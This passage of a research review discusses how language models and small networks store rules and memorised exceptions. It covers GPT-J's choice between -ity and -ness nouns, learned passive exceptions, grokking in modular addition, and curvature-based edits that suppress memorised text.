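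A simplified calculation with invented similarities shows that counting tokens instead of types can change which ending scores higher. The -ity noun from "manipulative" occurs 26 times and the -ness noun 1,544 times. Suppose "manipulative" has a similarity of 0.5 to "pepulative", and twenty other adjectives each have a similarity of 0.1 and form only -ity nouns, which occur 50 times each. If each noun counts once (types), -ity scores 0.5 + 20 × 0.1 = 2.5 and -ness scores 0.5. If every occurrence counts (tokens), -ity scores 0.5 × 26 + 20 × 0.1 × 50 = 113 and -ness scores 0.5 × 1,544 = 772, because "manipulativeness" is so common.

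### Do regular nouns depend on stored words too?

GPT-J might still work as the dual-mechanism account proposes, using stored examples for the variable endings and rules for the regular ones. To test this, Hofmann and colleagues took 48,995 real adjectives with ten different endings from the Pile and checked whether GPT-J gave the higher probability to the noun that was more common in its training text. It did so for 89.5 per cent of the adjectives overall, including 99.5 per cent of those ending in -ish, 84.2 per cent in -ive and 78.8 per cent in -ous. The ending -ive is a poor guide to which noun an adjective forms, so GPT-J must have retained a lot about individual words. That alone does not rule out a dual mechanism, which would also store unpredictable words.

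The more important test concerned frequency. Hofmann and colleagues took adjectives for which the Pile contains only one of the two nouns, and defined GPT-J's confidence as

log P(noun in the Pile) − log P(noun not in the Pile).

GPT-J's confidence in a noun such as "selfishness" can be measured by comparing its probability with that of "selfishity". GPT-J was more confident about nouns that occur more than a hundred times than about nouns that occur at most ten times, for all ten endings and with every prompt. If it produced regular nouns by rule and did not store them, it should have been equally confident about both groups.

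Frequency had less effect where the ending was more regular. Competition between -ity and -ness was measured by entropy, which is 0 if all adjectives with a given ending form the same kind of noun and 1 if they split evenly. Entropy accounted for about 75 per cent of the variation in the size of the frequency effect. An exemplar model would behave the same way. The neighbours of an -ish adjective all take -ness, so remembering the particular noun adds little. Remembering it helps more with an -ive adjective, because some of its neighbours take -ity and others take -ness.

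Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J uses no rule for any of these endings, and that a noun is regular when all the similar stored nouns have the same ending. The frequency effect is evidence against a system that never stores regular forms. But Pinker and Ullman had already accepted that people may store common regular past tenses as well as the rule, and GPT-J could likewise have a rule for adjectives in -ish and also store "selfishness".

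The measure of confidence is also problematic because training pushes a language model to give common words higher probabilities, regardless of how it forms them. Four of the study's twelve prompts, listed in an earlier version (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024), do not include the adjective. One is just "Noun:", followed by the candidate. A frequency effect with that prompt would show only that GPT-J gives common words higher probabilities, not how it turns adjectives into nouns. The effect also appeared with the other eight prompts, where this objection is weaker but still applies.

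It is also hard to infer a mechanism from a model's choices. The exemplar model keeps a list of words and compares each new word with them. GPT-J has no such list, and Hofmann and colleagues describe its stored words as distributed across its weights. Rumelhart and McClelland's network was also sensitive to similarity and frequency, though it kept no separate record of each verb. Hofmann and colleagues' study is therefore good evidence that likeness to known words affects GPT-J's choices, but it does not show whether GPT-J uses a store of exemplars or a single graded system.

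### GPT-4 and human judgements

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 English speakers to choose between the nouns. The exemplar model trained on types matched the majority choice best, at 76 per cent for -ive and 64 per cent for -ous. GPT-J matched it 63.2 and 50.3 per cent of the time, and GPT-4, a newer model from OpenAI, 44 and 40 per cent. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that people generalise from the number of different words that follow a pattern, whereas both language models depend too much on how often particular words occur.

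The human judgments are a weak standard, however, because only eleven people judged each adjective and they hardly agreed on the variable endings. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Hofmann and colleagues report 0.096 for -ive and 0.054 for -ous.

Ratings of real words support the claim about people more firmly. People find a rare word such as "precancellation" more familiar than its frequency would suggest, because they recognise its parts. Among 2,835 rare words, people gave higher familiarity ratings to those they could break into parts. GPT-J gave those words slightly lower probabilities than the others, in line with their slightly lower frequency in the Pile.

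The comparison with GPT-4 also limits how far the main result extends. The exemplar model trained on tokens agreed with GPT-4 on 80 per cent of the -ous adjectives but on only 50 per cent of the -ive ones, no better than chance. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's training text, so the researchers had to train the programs on the Pile instead, which may explain part of the mismatch. Both language models are now several generations old, and the researchers studied only -ity and -ness, which they chose because their use varies so much. A more uniform process, such as adding -ed to verbs, might work differently.

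### Exceptions that nobody points out

Some exceptions are harder to learn than "went" because no other form replaces the regular one. Most English verbs with an object can become passive, as in "the cup was dropped by a boy". But English speakers reject "five days was lasted by the vacation", although they accept "the vacation lasted five days". The fact that they have rarely if ever heard the passive of "last" cannot fully explain this, because they readily accept the passive of "defenestrate" (to throw someone out of a window), which few of them have heard either.

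Leong and Linzen (2023), in *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules*, asked whether a language model can learn such exceptions from text alone. They had 84 English speakers rate active and passive sentences, each using one of 28 verbs, on a scale of 0 to 100. On average, the passive scored 59.4 points lower than the active for verbs of duration such as "last", but only 8 points lower for a group that included "emit" and "discharge".

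They then trained small GPT-2-style models on 100 million words, roughly what an English speaker has heard by adolescence, and compared the probabilities the models gave to the same sentences. The models' preference for the active over the passive had a correlation of 0.71 with people's, so the models had learned which verbs resist the passive, and to what degree. These preferences were only weakly related to how often each verb appeared in the active and the passive. Across all the verbs, the ratio of active to passive sentences had a correlation of only 0.21 with the models' preferences, although "last" occurred 5,666 times in the active and four times in the passive.

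*Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (Leong and Linzen, 2024) tests what causes a model to treat a verb as an exception by changing the training text, because a correlation cannot show the cause. In the original text, "drop" occurred 3,279 times in active sentences with an object and 1,146 times in the passive. Leong and Linzen kept 3,253 of the active sentences and only 18 of the passive ones, which gave "drop" the same active-to-passive ratio as "last", and trained new models from scratch. They did this for twelve pairs of verbs.

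In all twelve cases the altered verb became less acceptable in the passive, while the other verbs showed no significant change. A model can thus learn that one verb is an exception without losing the general pattern. A graded system could learn this without a separate store for exceptions, if the evidence about "drop" mainly affected "drop". In most cases the altered verb still resisted the passive less than the verb it was matched with, so frequency was not the only cue.

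Meaning also seems to affect which verbs the models accept in the passive. Linguists have proposed that a verb can become passive if its object is affected by the action, as a cup is when somebody drops it. When Leong and Linzen replaced "dropped" and similar verbs with "cost" or "resembled" in some active sentences, the models accepted passives with "cost" and "resemble" more readily. This did not consistently work for "last". They also added an invented verb that appeared only in the active. The more often it appeared, up to 2,000 times, the less readily the models accepted its passive. But the models accepted the passive slightly less readily when the verb's objects were strongly affected, the opposite of what the proposal predicts. The evidence on meaning is therefore mixed, while the effect of frequency is consistent.

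### Learning a rare pattern from its relatives

If models generalise by likeness, they should be able to learn a pattern they have never seen from others that resemble it. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied the phrase "a beautiful five days", which is unusual because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. They trained models on about 100 million words. A model passed a test item if it scored the correct phrase higher than all four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days". The models passed about 70 per cent of the items, compared with 6.25 per cent expected from guessing. New models trained without the 2,448 examples the researchers could detect still passed 47 per cent.

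Misra and Mahowald also removed related phrases from the training text to find out what these models had learned from. Without expressions such as "a few days" and "six months is a long time", the models gave much lower scores to the unseen pattern. Removing a large amount of unrelated text lowered the scores less. Removing phrases such as "the beautiful five days", which differ from the unseen pattern by a single word, barely changed them.

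The likeness that mattered was therefore abstract and did not depend on shared wording. Like "a beautiful five days", the phrases "a few days" and "six months is a long time" treat a plural quantity as a single unit. An exemplar model could use this kind of likeness, but it would need some way to represent the abstract property. Its behaviour would then be hard to distinguish from that of a system with a rule about quantities.

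Misra and Mahowald also compared two sets of 1,224 examples, one with a wide range of words in the pattern and one with more repetition. The varied set usually helped the models more with new phrases. This qualifies the finding that GPT-J depends on tokens. A common word can strongly influence the words most similar to it, as "manipulativeness" seems to do for "pepulative", while variety makes a model more likely to extend the whole pattern. Ma and Gao's past-tense networks likewise needed many different regular verbs to learn the regular ending well.

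### The missing direct test

A direct test would be to find the parts of a large language model that produce "walked", disable them, and check whether the model still produces "went". We know of no study that has done this, and few studies of grammar in language models intervene on the model at all. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on the subject published up to July 2025 and found that only 19 per cent used methods that do so. More than half of the results came from BERT, an early language model, and its variants.

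*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) is the nearest attempt. Africa looked for the attention heads that GPT-2 Small needs to choose between forms such as "walk" and "walks", replacing the outputs of the other heads with outputs from unrelated prompts and measuring how well the remaining ones did. Twelve of the model's 144 heads were enough for the simplest sentences, but sentences with irregular verbs needed 97.

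The experiment does not show that the 85 additional heads store exceptions. Its example of an irregular verb is "eat", which is irregular in the past tense but forms "eats" in the regular way. The search also covered only attention heads, so it would have missed anything stored in the MLPs. GPT-2 Small did poorly on even the simplest task, choosing correctly 70 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the twelve heads.

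*Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026) offers causal evidence on real irregular verbs, though from networks trained on Japanese past tenses and not from a large language model. One type of irregular verb made up less than 1 per cent of the data but accounted for 30 to 43 per cent of the remaining errors. Removing only that type from training improved performance on new verbs more than removing all the irregular verbs did. The exceptions evidently affected what the networks learned about other verbs, and some may have helped. This is easier to explain if exceptions and regular verbs share weights, but the experiment did not examine the weights.

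Researchers could test the exemplar account of GPT-J in a similar way, by training two models on the same text but removing "manipulativeness" from one model's copy. If models form the noun for "pepulative" by analogy with "manipulativeness", the model that never saw that word should be more likely to choose "pepulativity".

### What an editor would have to change

If a rule is only the combined effect of many similar cases, a developer may find no single thing to edit. Suppose a developer wanted GPT-J to use -ity after -ish. On the exemplar account, each of the 1,502 -ish nouns in the Pile supports -ness. Changing "selfishness" to "selfishity" might affect a few similar words, but the other nouns would still support the old pattern. Editing one word could also have unwanted effects on others. For example, weakening "manipulativeness" might change the noun the model forms from "pepulative".

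The difficulty may be smaller than this suggests, because a model that learns from separate cases need not store them separately. In Farné and colleagues' mathematical model, small contributions from thousands of cases add up to a component that encodes the rule. If GPT-J's weights combine the -ish nouns in a similar way, an editor might be able to change that shared component directly, but doing so would risk changing every word that depends on it, including any exceptions. A norm such as keeping confidences, which a model may have learned from thousands of stories, conversations and professional codes, could be stored in the same way, but these experiments on words cannot establish whether it is.

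## Can memorised exceptions be cut out of a small network while the rule survives?

An experimenter has to find a rule or an exception in a network before cutting it out. That is hard in GPT-J, because nobody knows what a rule for -ness would look like in the weights. Small networks that learn modular addition are easier to study, because researchers have worked out an exact form that the addition rule can take. Experimenters have removed memorised exceptions from these networks and left the rule working, although more recent results show that the rule and the exceptions can share neurons. The exceptions in these experiments are all wrong sums, so we can apply the results to norms only by analogy.

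### A rule with a known form

Modular addition works like a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, numbered 0 to 96, the count returns to 0 after 96, so 60 + 50 gives 110 − 97 = 13. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 pairs of numbers to add. The network trains on some of these pairs and is tested on the rest to see whether it has learned the rule. It receives each number as a separate symbol, with no digits and nothing to indicate that 60 comes after 59.

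The experimenter creates exceptions by giving some of the training sums random answers, such as 60 + 50 = 41. Nothing about 60 or 50 predicts 41, so the network can produce it only by memorising it. Accuracy on unseen sums measures how well the network has learned the rule, and the share of random answers it reproduces measures how much it has memorised. Rule and exception are harder to separate in verbs, because exceptions such as "kept" are partly regular.

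Much of this research follows *Grokking* (2022), in which Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers on tables of this kind. A network trained on half the table for division modulo 97 got nearly all its training cases right within 1,000 steps, but needed almost a million steps to do as well on unseen cases. They called this delayed learning of the rule "grokking". They also created exceptions by replacing the answers to up to 3,000 training cases with answers from other cases. The networks memorised all the exceptions, and up to 1,000 exceptions had little effect on how well the networks learned the rule. A small network can therefore hold a rule and many exceptions at once, but this experiment did not examine how it stores them.

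### Pruning the exceptions and pruning the rule

In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) examined the inside of a network with a single layer of 500 neurons between input and output. They trained it on half of the addition table and gave 35 per cent of those sums, about 1,650, random answers. The network reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and still got nearly every unseen sum right.

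Each neuron in this network has 97 weights for the first number, 97 for the second and 97 for the possible answers. In a neuron that serves the rule, each list of weights rises and falls in a wave, with a whole number of cycles, k, over the 97 values. The neuron adds its weights for the two numbers, a and b, and squares the result. Squaring multiplies the two waves together, and a product of two cosines contains the cosine of their sum, which here depends on a + b. The output weights compare this with each possible answer, c. Across many neurons, the support for c is roughly proportional to the average of

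cos(2πk(a + b − c)/97)

over their different values of k. For 60 + 50 and the answer 13, a + b − c is 97, so every cosine equals 1. For any other answer the cosines differ from neuron to neuron and largely cancel out.

To find the neurons that work this way, Doshi and colleagues split each list of weights into 97 wave components and measured how far a few of them dominate. If sᵢ is the strength of component i, the score is

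Σsᵢ⁴ / (Σsᵢ²)².

A list with all its strength in one component scores 1, a list split equally between two scores 1/2, and a list spread evenly over all 97 scores 1/97. Physicists call this score the inverse participation ratio. A neuron's overall score is the average of its three lists' scores. In the trained network, the neurons fell into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group.

Doshi and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time. When they started with the lowest-scoring neurons, the network gradually lost the memorised wrong answers but stayed accurate on unseen sums. Its accuracy on the whole training set levelled off at about 65 per cent, the proportion of training sums with correct answers. When they started with the highest-scoring neurons, accuracy on unseen sums fell while the network went on reproducing the wrong answers, which it kept for longer than the correct answers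 it had been trained on.

This is a double dissociation like the one reported in patients, but in an artificial network we can also look at how the two groups of neurons interact. For a sum with a memorised wrong answer, the network's output had a higher peak at the wrong answer and a lower one at the correct answer. The network was therefore still computing the rule's answer, but the memorised one outweighed it. Du and colleagues found a similar trace of the correct answer in their addition model. Both results fit the account of a shared rule with corrections.

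The two studies differ on whether the exceptions need the rule. Du and colleagues impaired memorised answers by erasing an intermediate step in the reasoning, whereas the wrong answers in the single-layer network survived the loss of the rule's neurons. The number of layers may explain the difference. With only one layer of neurons, a memorising neuron cannot use a rule neuron's output. Du and colleagues' models had four or eight layers, so later layers could build on the results of earlier ones. Large language models have many more layers, so their exceptions could also depend on the rule.

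The low-scoring neurons also helped to cancel small unwanted terms that the rule's calculation leaves in the output. Removing these neurons rarely changed which answer scored highest, but it made the answers' scores less exact. An editor who checked only accuracy would have missed this side effect.

### How training can erase exceptions

Exceptions can also disappear during training. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so a weight stays large only if the training data keep pushing it up. It is a standard form of regularisation, a term for methods that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely.

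Doshi and colleagues repeated the experiment with different amounts of weight decay. In every row of this table, the network got nearly all unseen sums right.

| Weight decay | Wrong answers reproduced | Output for sums with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all | Wrong answer scores higher |
| 5 | Some | Wrong and correct answers score about the same |
| 15 | Almost none | Correct answer scores much higher |

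With enough regularisation, the network first learned both the rule and the wrong answers, then abruptly lost the wrong answers. After that, it correctly answered sums it had only ever seen with a wrong answer. This would count as over-regularisation in children, but here it corrects mistakes. Nearly all the low-scoring, memorising neurons had gone and there were more high-scoring, rule neurons, so weight decay had in effect turned one kind into the other. At a weight decay of 20, the network learned the rule and then lost the rule too, though this happened only with certain network designs and training methods.

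*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives the most developed explanation of why weight decay favours the rule. Training with weight decay minimises the error on the training data plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so it favours whatever produces strong outputs from small weights. A rule already covers any new case that follows it, so its penalty stays the same as the training set grows. The penalty for memorising rises with each additional case. Memorising should therefore have the smaller penalty when there are very few cases, and the rule should have the smaller penalty above some critical number.

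Varma and colleagues took a network that had already learned the rule and trained it further on a much smaller part of the same table. The network went back to memorising and lost the rule, even though none of the remaining cases contradicted it.

These networks had no exceptions to learn, so memorising gave the same answers as the rule but with a larger penalty on the weights. Losing a real exception would increase the training error. On this theory, an exception should survive only if the error it prevents outweighs the penalty on the weights it needs. Rare exceptions would be most at risk, since losing them adds least to the total error.

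An exception can also vanish from a network's answers while remaining in its weights, so the answers alone can't show whether the exception has been lost or merely suppressed. At a weight decay of 5, the network gave the correct answer to some of the sums with wrong labels. When Doshi and colleagues removed its high-scoring neurons, it reproduced more of the wrong answers, because the rule no longer outweighed them. They also found that batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output, could stop the network from giving the wrong answers by turning down the output of the low-scoring neurons without removing them.

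Regularisation does not have to erase exceptions, however. In the similarity measure that Farné and colleagues analysed, aρ + bρ², the first term carries the rule and the second makes room for exceptions. If a fraction ε of the labels is random and the learner minimises squared error, the best amount of regularisation for learning the rule is

a(π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − b,

or zero if this is negative. With one label in ten random, it comes to about 0.94a − b. If b is smaller than 0.94a, the learner can reach its best performance on new cases only by giving up some of the exceptions. If b equals 0.94a, it needs no regularisation and keeps every exception. A larger b also preserves the exceptions, but the learner then does worse on new cases.

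They also trained networks, without weight decay, to tell cats from dogs in photographs and to memorise a random label for each of 1,228 cars. They then refitted only the last layer, with varying amounts of regularisation. A four-layer network still gave every car its memorised label at its best setting for cats and dogs. A network whose earlier layers had been left at their random starting values mislabelled many of the cars at its own best setting. But cars are neither cats nor dogs, so these labels did not contradict the rule in the way that "went" contradicts the -ed rule.

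### Rule and exceptions in the same neurons

The pruning results suggest that some neurons hold the rule and others hold the exceptions. Liu and Lu (2026) tested this idea with many more exceptions in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*. They trained a network on half the table for addition modulo 113, with wrong answers for up to 80 per cent of the training sums. At 80 per cent, the training set had about 5,100 wrong sums and 1,300 correct ones. The network memorised the wrong answers and did badly on unseen sums, as though it had never learned the rule.

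Liu and Lu then filtered the weights instead of removing neurons. For each neuron, they found the strongest frequency in its output weights and kept only that frequency in all three lists of weights. The filtered network got almost every unseen sum right. The original network had learned the rule even though four out of five training answers were wrong, but the memorised answers had hidden it. A second network built from the discarded parts still reproduced many of the wrong answers and did poorly on new sums.

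They also tried keeping only the neurons with the highest periodicity scores, and chose how many to keep by testing on a separate set of correct sums. This improved accuracy on unseen sums, especially when there were few wrong answers, but much less than filtering did. Filtering the selected neurons improved accuracy further, but still not as much as filtering the whole network, so the discarded neurons must have held part of the rule.

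A calculation with invented numbers shows why removing neurons can fail where filtering works. Suppose that, on a new sum, each of 100 neurons adds 1 to the score of the correct answer. Each also adds random interference, with a typical size of 10, from the wrong answers it has memorised. If the interference is independent between neurons, its total grows with the square root of their number, so it is about 100, the same as the rule's total. Removing half of the neurons leaves 50 from the rule and about 71 from interference, so the interference is now larger than the rule's contribution. Filtering removes the interference from every neuron and keeps all 100 from the rule.

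Liu and Lu also looked for the smallest group of low-ranked neurons that could reproduce the wrong answers. In large networks, this group did not overlap with the group they had selected for the rule. But the filtering result shows that neurons outside the rule group still carried part of the rule. A group can be sufficient for a task without containing everything the network has learned about it, so the lack of overlap does not show that the rule and the wrong answers are stored separately.

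These results are compatible with those of Doshi and colleagues. With 35 per cent of the answers wrong, the rule's signal was strong enough to survive the loss of many neurons, so pruning did little visible harm, but with 80 per cent wrong, the signal was weak and spread more thinly. Liu and Lu also mostly used neurons that pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, whereas Doshi and colleagues used neurons that square their input.

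The memorised answers depended more on this detail than the rule did. When Liu and Lu replaced the neurons' response with squaring after training, accuracy on unseen sums stayed the same or rose, but the network reproduced fewer of the memorised wrong answers. A crude change to a network can therefore damage exceptions while leaving the rule intact, and anyone who edits a model and tests only the rule would miss that damage.

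Filtering also worked less well in a transformer. When Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in the transformer's last layer, accuracy on unseen sums rose from 76.8 to 87.8 per cent, but the network still reproduced 36.8 per cent of the wrong answers. Even in the simpler network, the outputs of the kept and discarded parts do not add up to the original output, because a neuron's response to the combined input is not the sum of its responses to each part.

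### Which does a network learn first?

The order of learning matters because a network can store an exception as a correction to the rule only after it has learned the rule. Stopping training early to avoid memorised errors also works only if the network learns the rule first.

Du and colleagues studied an addition model that saw some sums only with wrong answers during training. After 4,000 training steps, the model gave the correct answer to nearly all of these sums. After about 5,000 steps, it began to give the memorised wrong answers instead.

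Liu and Lu found the opposite order. In the first stage of training, their networks learned the wrong answers slightly sooner than the correct ones, and accuracy on unseen sums improved much later. The lead was larger when there were fewer wrong answers. They attribute this lead to using the whole training set for every update, which can give each case in the smaller group more influence. They expect the effect to weaken or disappear when each update uses a small batch, as is usual with large models.

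Liu and Lu report the same effect in a network that recognises handwritten digits, but their figures do not support this. With 5 per cent of the labels wrong, the network matched 10.87 per cent of the wrong labels and 2.86 per cent of the correct ones after one pass through the data. If each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the nine other digits, a network that misreads about 97 per cent of the images will match about 10.8 per cent of the wrong labels by chance. The higher match on wrong labels could therefore arise without memorisation. The evidence from arithmetic is better because those networks went on to learn the wrong answers completely. Together with the results from Du and colleagues, it suggests that the order of learning depends on how the network is trained.

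### From wrong sums to norms

The exceptions in these experiments are mistakes, so the network is better off without them, but losing the exceptions to a norm would often be harmful. If a model lost the danger exception to keeping confidences, it would keep a secret even when disclosing it could save somebody's life. The training data may contain nothing that distinguishes legitimate exceptions from mistakes. In the model of Farné and colleagues, for example, only the evaluator knows which labels are worth keeping. A developer who relied on regularisation to remove a model's mistakes could therefore erase legitimate exceptions too.

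Filtering also required Liu and Lu to know what the rule looked like in the weights. The periodicity score can miss a rule just because the numbers are listed in a different order. Multiplication modulo a prime number is a form of addition, because every number except 0 can be written as a power of one suitable base, and multiplying powers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Power and colleagues explain that a network cannot distinguish the two operations if it receives the numbers as unrelated symbols. But selecting neurons by their periodicity score brought no noticeable improvement on multiplication, because the waves appear only if we list the numbers in order of their exponents.

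A mathematician can find that order, but nobody knows the equivalent for a value such as "keep confidences". Liu and Lu's alternative score measures how much a neuron could contribute to the output. It can be calculated without that knowledge, and it helped with multiplication. However, it can only select whole neurons, so it cannot separate a rule from exceptions stored in the same neurons. Researchers who work on large language models have turned to more general signs of memorisation, such as loss curvature.

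Legitimate exceptions to norms also tend to have a structure that random errors lack. Power and colleagues included an operation with this kind of structure, in which the network had to divide the first number by the second if the second was odd, and subtract the second from the first if it was even. For 10 and 5 the answer was 2, and for 10 and 4 it was 6. The networks learned this well enough to fill in unseen parts of the table. Each condition covered about half of the cases, so neither was a rare exception, but the result shows that a network can learn when to switch from one rule to another.

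An editor relying on the periodicity score might mistake part of such a network for memorisation. Subtraction produces waves when the numbers are in their usual order, but division, like multiplication, does not. Removing the low-scoring neurons could therefore destroy the network's ability to divide, even though it had learned division as a rule.

The efficiency argument is more encouraging for exceptions that have a reason behind them. One principle, such as protecting life, can cover thousands of cases without needing much larger weights, so weight decay should be less likely to remove it than to remove thousands of unrelated wrong sums. This is a prediction from arithmetic, and Varma and colleagues did not test it on any exceptions. An experimenter could easily test it in the same small networks by making every answer one higher than usual whenever the second number is 7, leaving some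 of those sums out of training, and checking whether the network still applies the exception to them after pruning or weight decay has removed the unrelated wrong sums.

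## Are particular cases stored apart from general skills in large language models?

Liu and Lu's filtering works only when researchers know what form a rule takes in the weights. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for a sign of memorisation that doesn't require this knowledge. They ranked the parts of a model's weights by how much each affects its average error, then removed those with the least effect. The model almost stopped reciting memorised text but reasoned about as well as before. Its arithmetic and knowledge of facts got worse, but less than its recitation did. All of this evidence comes from text, facts, sums and images, not from norms.

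### Sharp for one case, flat on average

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of error. A language model's loss on a word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. Loss curvature is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction, meaning a particular combination of changes to many weights. Near a minimum, a small step of size ε in a direction with curvature c raises the loss by about cε²/2.

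Earlier researchers had found that the loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved, meaning that a small change to certain weights stops the model from reproducing the exact text. Merullo and colleagues averaged the loss over many texts instead and found the opposite pattern, in which the loss curves only slightly when the weights used for memorised text change.

A toy calculation shows why. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages, each in its own direction. Each direction has curvature 100 for its own passage and 0 for the other 999, so its average curvature is 100/1,000 = 0.1. A direction that supports grammar might have a curvature of only 1 for every passage, so its average is 1. Each memorised direction is therefore a hundred times sharper than the grammar direction for its own passage, but ten times flatter on average.

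Low average curvature therefore means that few inputs depend on a direction. It doesn't measure what the direction does for those inputs, so a general rule that rarely applies in the texts could look the same as a memorised sentence by this measure.

### Sorting the parts of a weight matrix

Calculating curvature exactly requires a number for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ for a model with 7 billion weights. Merullo and colleagues instead used K-FAC, an approximation that builds the curvature of each weight matrix from two much smaller tables.

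They ran about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model. For each matrix W, they recorded the activations a that went into it and the gradients g at its output, which measure how much the loss would change if each output value changed slightly. They then averaged the products of these vectors:

A = average of aaᵀ, G = average of ggᵀ.

The eigenvectors of A are a set of perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each with a number μ for how strongly the inputs use it. The eigenvectors of G are output directions u₁, u₂ and so on, each with a number λ for how sensitive the loss is to it. Pairing an output direction with an input direction gives one component of the matrix, and the whole matrix is the sum of these components:

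W = Σ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.

The average curvature of a component is roughly λᵢμⱼ. It is high when the inputs tend to be large along the component's input direction and the loss is sensitive to changes along its output direction.

The edit ranks the components by curvature, keeps those with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if the λs are 8 and 2 and the μs are 5 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 40, 10, 8 and 2, which add up to 60. If the chosen share is at least 60 per cent of that total, the edit keeps only the first component and sets the other three to zero.

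Merullo and colleagues used a list of memorised texts to decide which layers to edit and how heavily, but the procedure itself does not need one. In OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights and public training data, they chose layers 23 to 25 and kept 60 per cent of the curvature in two of each layer's MLP matrices.

### What the edit removed

To measure recitation, they gave the model 64 tokens from a passage it had memorised and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested whether it could supply the last eight tokens of historical quotations. For comparison, they used BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that uses examples of the text to be forgotten to learn which weights to switch off. They also tried a simpler edit based on singular value decomposition (SVD), which ranks the parts of a matrix by their size and uses no data.

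| Model | Training passages recited (%) | Quotations recited (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.04 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.84 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.59 |
| SVD edit | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.49 |

BalancedSubnet worked well on passages like those it had trained on but left most of the quotations intact. The curvature edit suppressed quotations that nobody had targeted, so many unrelated memorised texts must depend on low-curvature components. The edit also made the model more uncertain about ordinary text, raising its perplexity, a measure of that uncertainty, by a fifth. A perplexity of 19 is like choosing among 19 equally likely tokens.

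The SVD edit did almost as well, which weakens the case that curvature itself matters. Curvature had a clearer advantage in an image classifier that Merullo and colleagues had trained with random labels on a tenth of its pictures. The exceptions here were errors, as in the small networks. Both edits cut the share of wrong labels the classifier reproduced from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent. But it gave the true label for 66.5 per cent of the mislabelled pictures after the curvature edit, compared with 58.9 per cent after the SVD edit. The curvature edit also raised its accuracy on new pictures from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent.

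The language model could still continue some very familiar text, such as the preamble to the US Constitution, but after "Double, double toil and trouble" it only repeated "toil and trouble". Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have erased the memories, and they expect that further training could bring some of them back.

We cannot tell from this edit, or from any deletion of exceptions, whether memorised text is stored separately or as a correction to shared skills. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) summarises earlier findings that recalling a memorised paragraph depends on many triggers scattered through it, with the model's general language ability filling the gaps. If so, recitation also uses the shared components, and the flat components supply only what is specific to the passage.

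### From recitation to reasoning

Merullo and colleagues then gave the edited model a range of standard tests. The table shows how much of its original score it kept.

| Task | Share of original score kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16 |
| Mathematics | 66–74 |
| Recalling facts from memory | 74–86 |
| Answering questions with a source supplied | 93–99 |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |

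The effect on facts is clearest in TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. When the model had to answer from memory, its score fell from 78.0 to 64.8 per cent. When it could read the relevant Wikipedia article, its score fell only from 76.0 to 72.0 per cent. The edit mostly damaged recall rather than the ability to understand a question.

In mathematics, the edited model often reasoned correctly and then miscalculated. In one problem, Seattle had 20 sheep, Charleston had four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse had twice as many as Charleston. The model correctly worked out that Charleston had 80 and Toulouse had 160, but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On true-or-false expressions built from "and", "or" and "not", its score rose from 76.4 to 81.2 per cent after the edit.

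Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the damage to arithmetic. The model may have memorised many individual sums, or it may calculate with precise machinery that it rarely uses for other text. The second explanation is plausible because small networks can learn addition as a rule. If it is correct, the edit damaged a rule because the rule had such a narrow use. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account from the company where the researchers work, acknowledges that the method can be "heavy-handed".

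BalancedSubnet did much less harm to factual recall and arithmetic than the curvature edit. After BalancedSubnet, the model scored 76.6 per cent on TriviaQA and 61.0 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The unedited model scored 67.5 per cent on GSM8K, and the curvature edit lowered that to 44.7. The curvature edit also worked on memorised text that nobody had listed, but it damaged the model's factual recall and arithmetic in the process.

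Common facts survived better than rare ones. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive. Accuracy on the most common kinds changed by a few points at most, but on chief executives, the rarest kind, it fell by 78 per cent of its original value. The frequency ranking is only approximate, because it comes from an earlier model with different training data. Chief executives also change, so the training data will contain conflicting answers, and that alone might make these facts fragile.

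### Layers and data

The separation does not appear in every layer of a network. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) tested for it in small image classifiers, where they could calculate each layer's curvature without K-FAC. They trained one classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. When they kept only the 45 sharpest directions in the first layer, the classifier retained nearly all its accuracy on the photographs but gave fewer than 30 per cent of the noise images their memorised labels. In the last layer, accuracy on both sets of images rose together as they kept more directions, so removing directions there could not erase the memorised labels without also reducing accuracy on the photographs.

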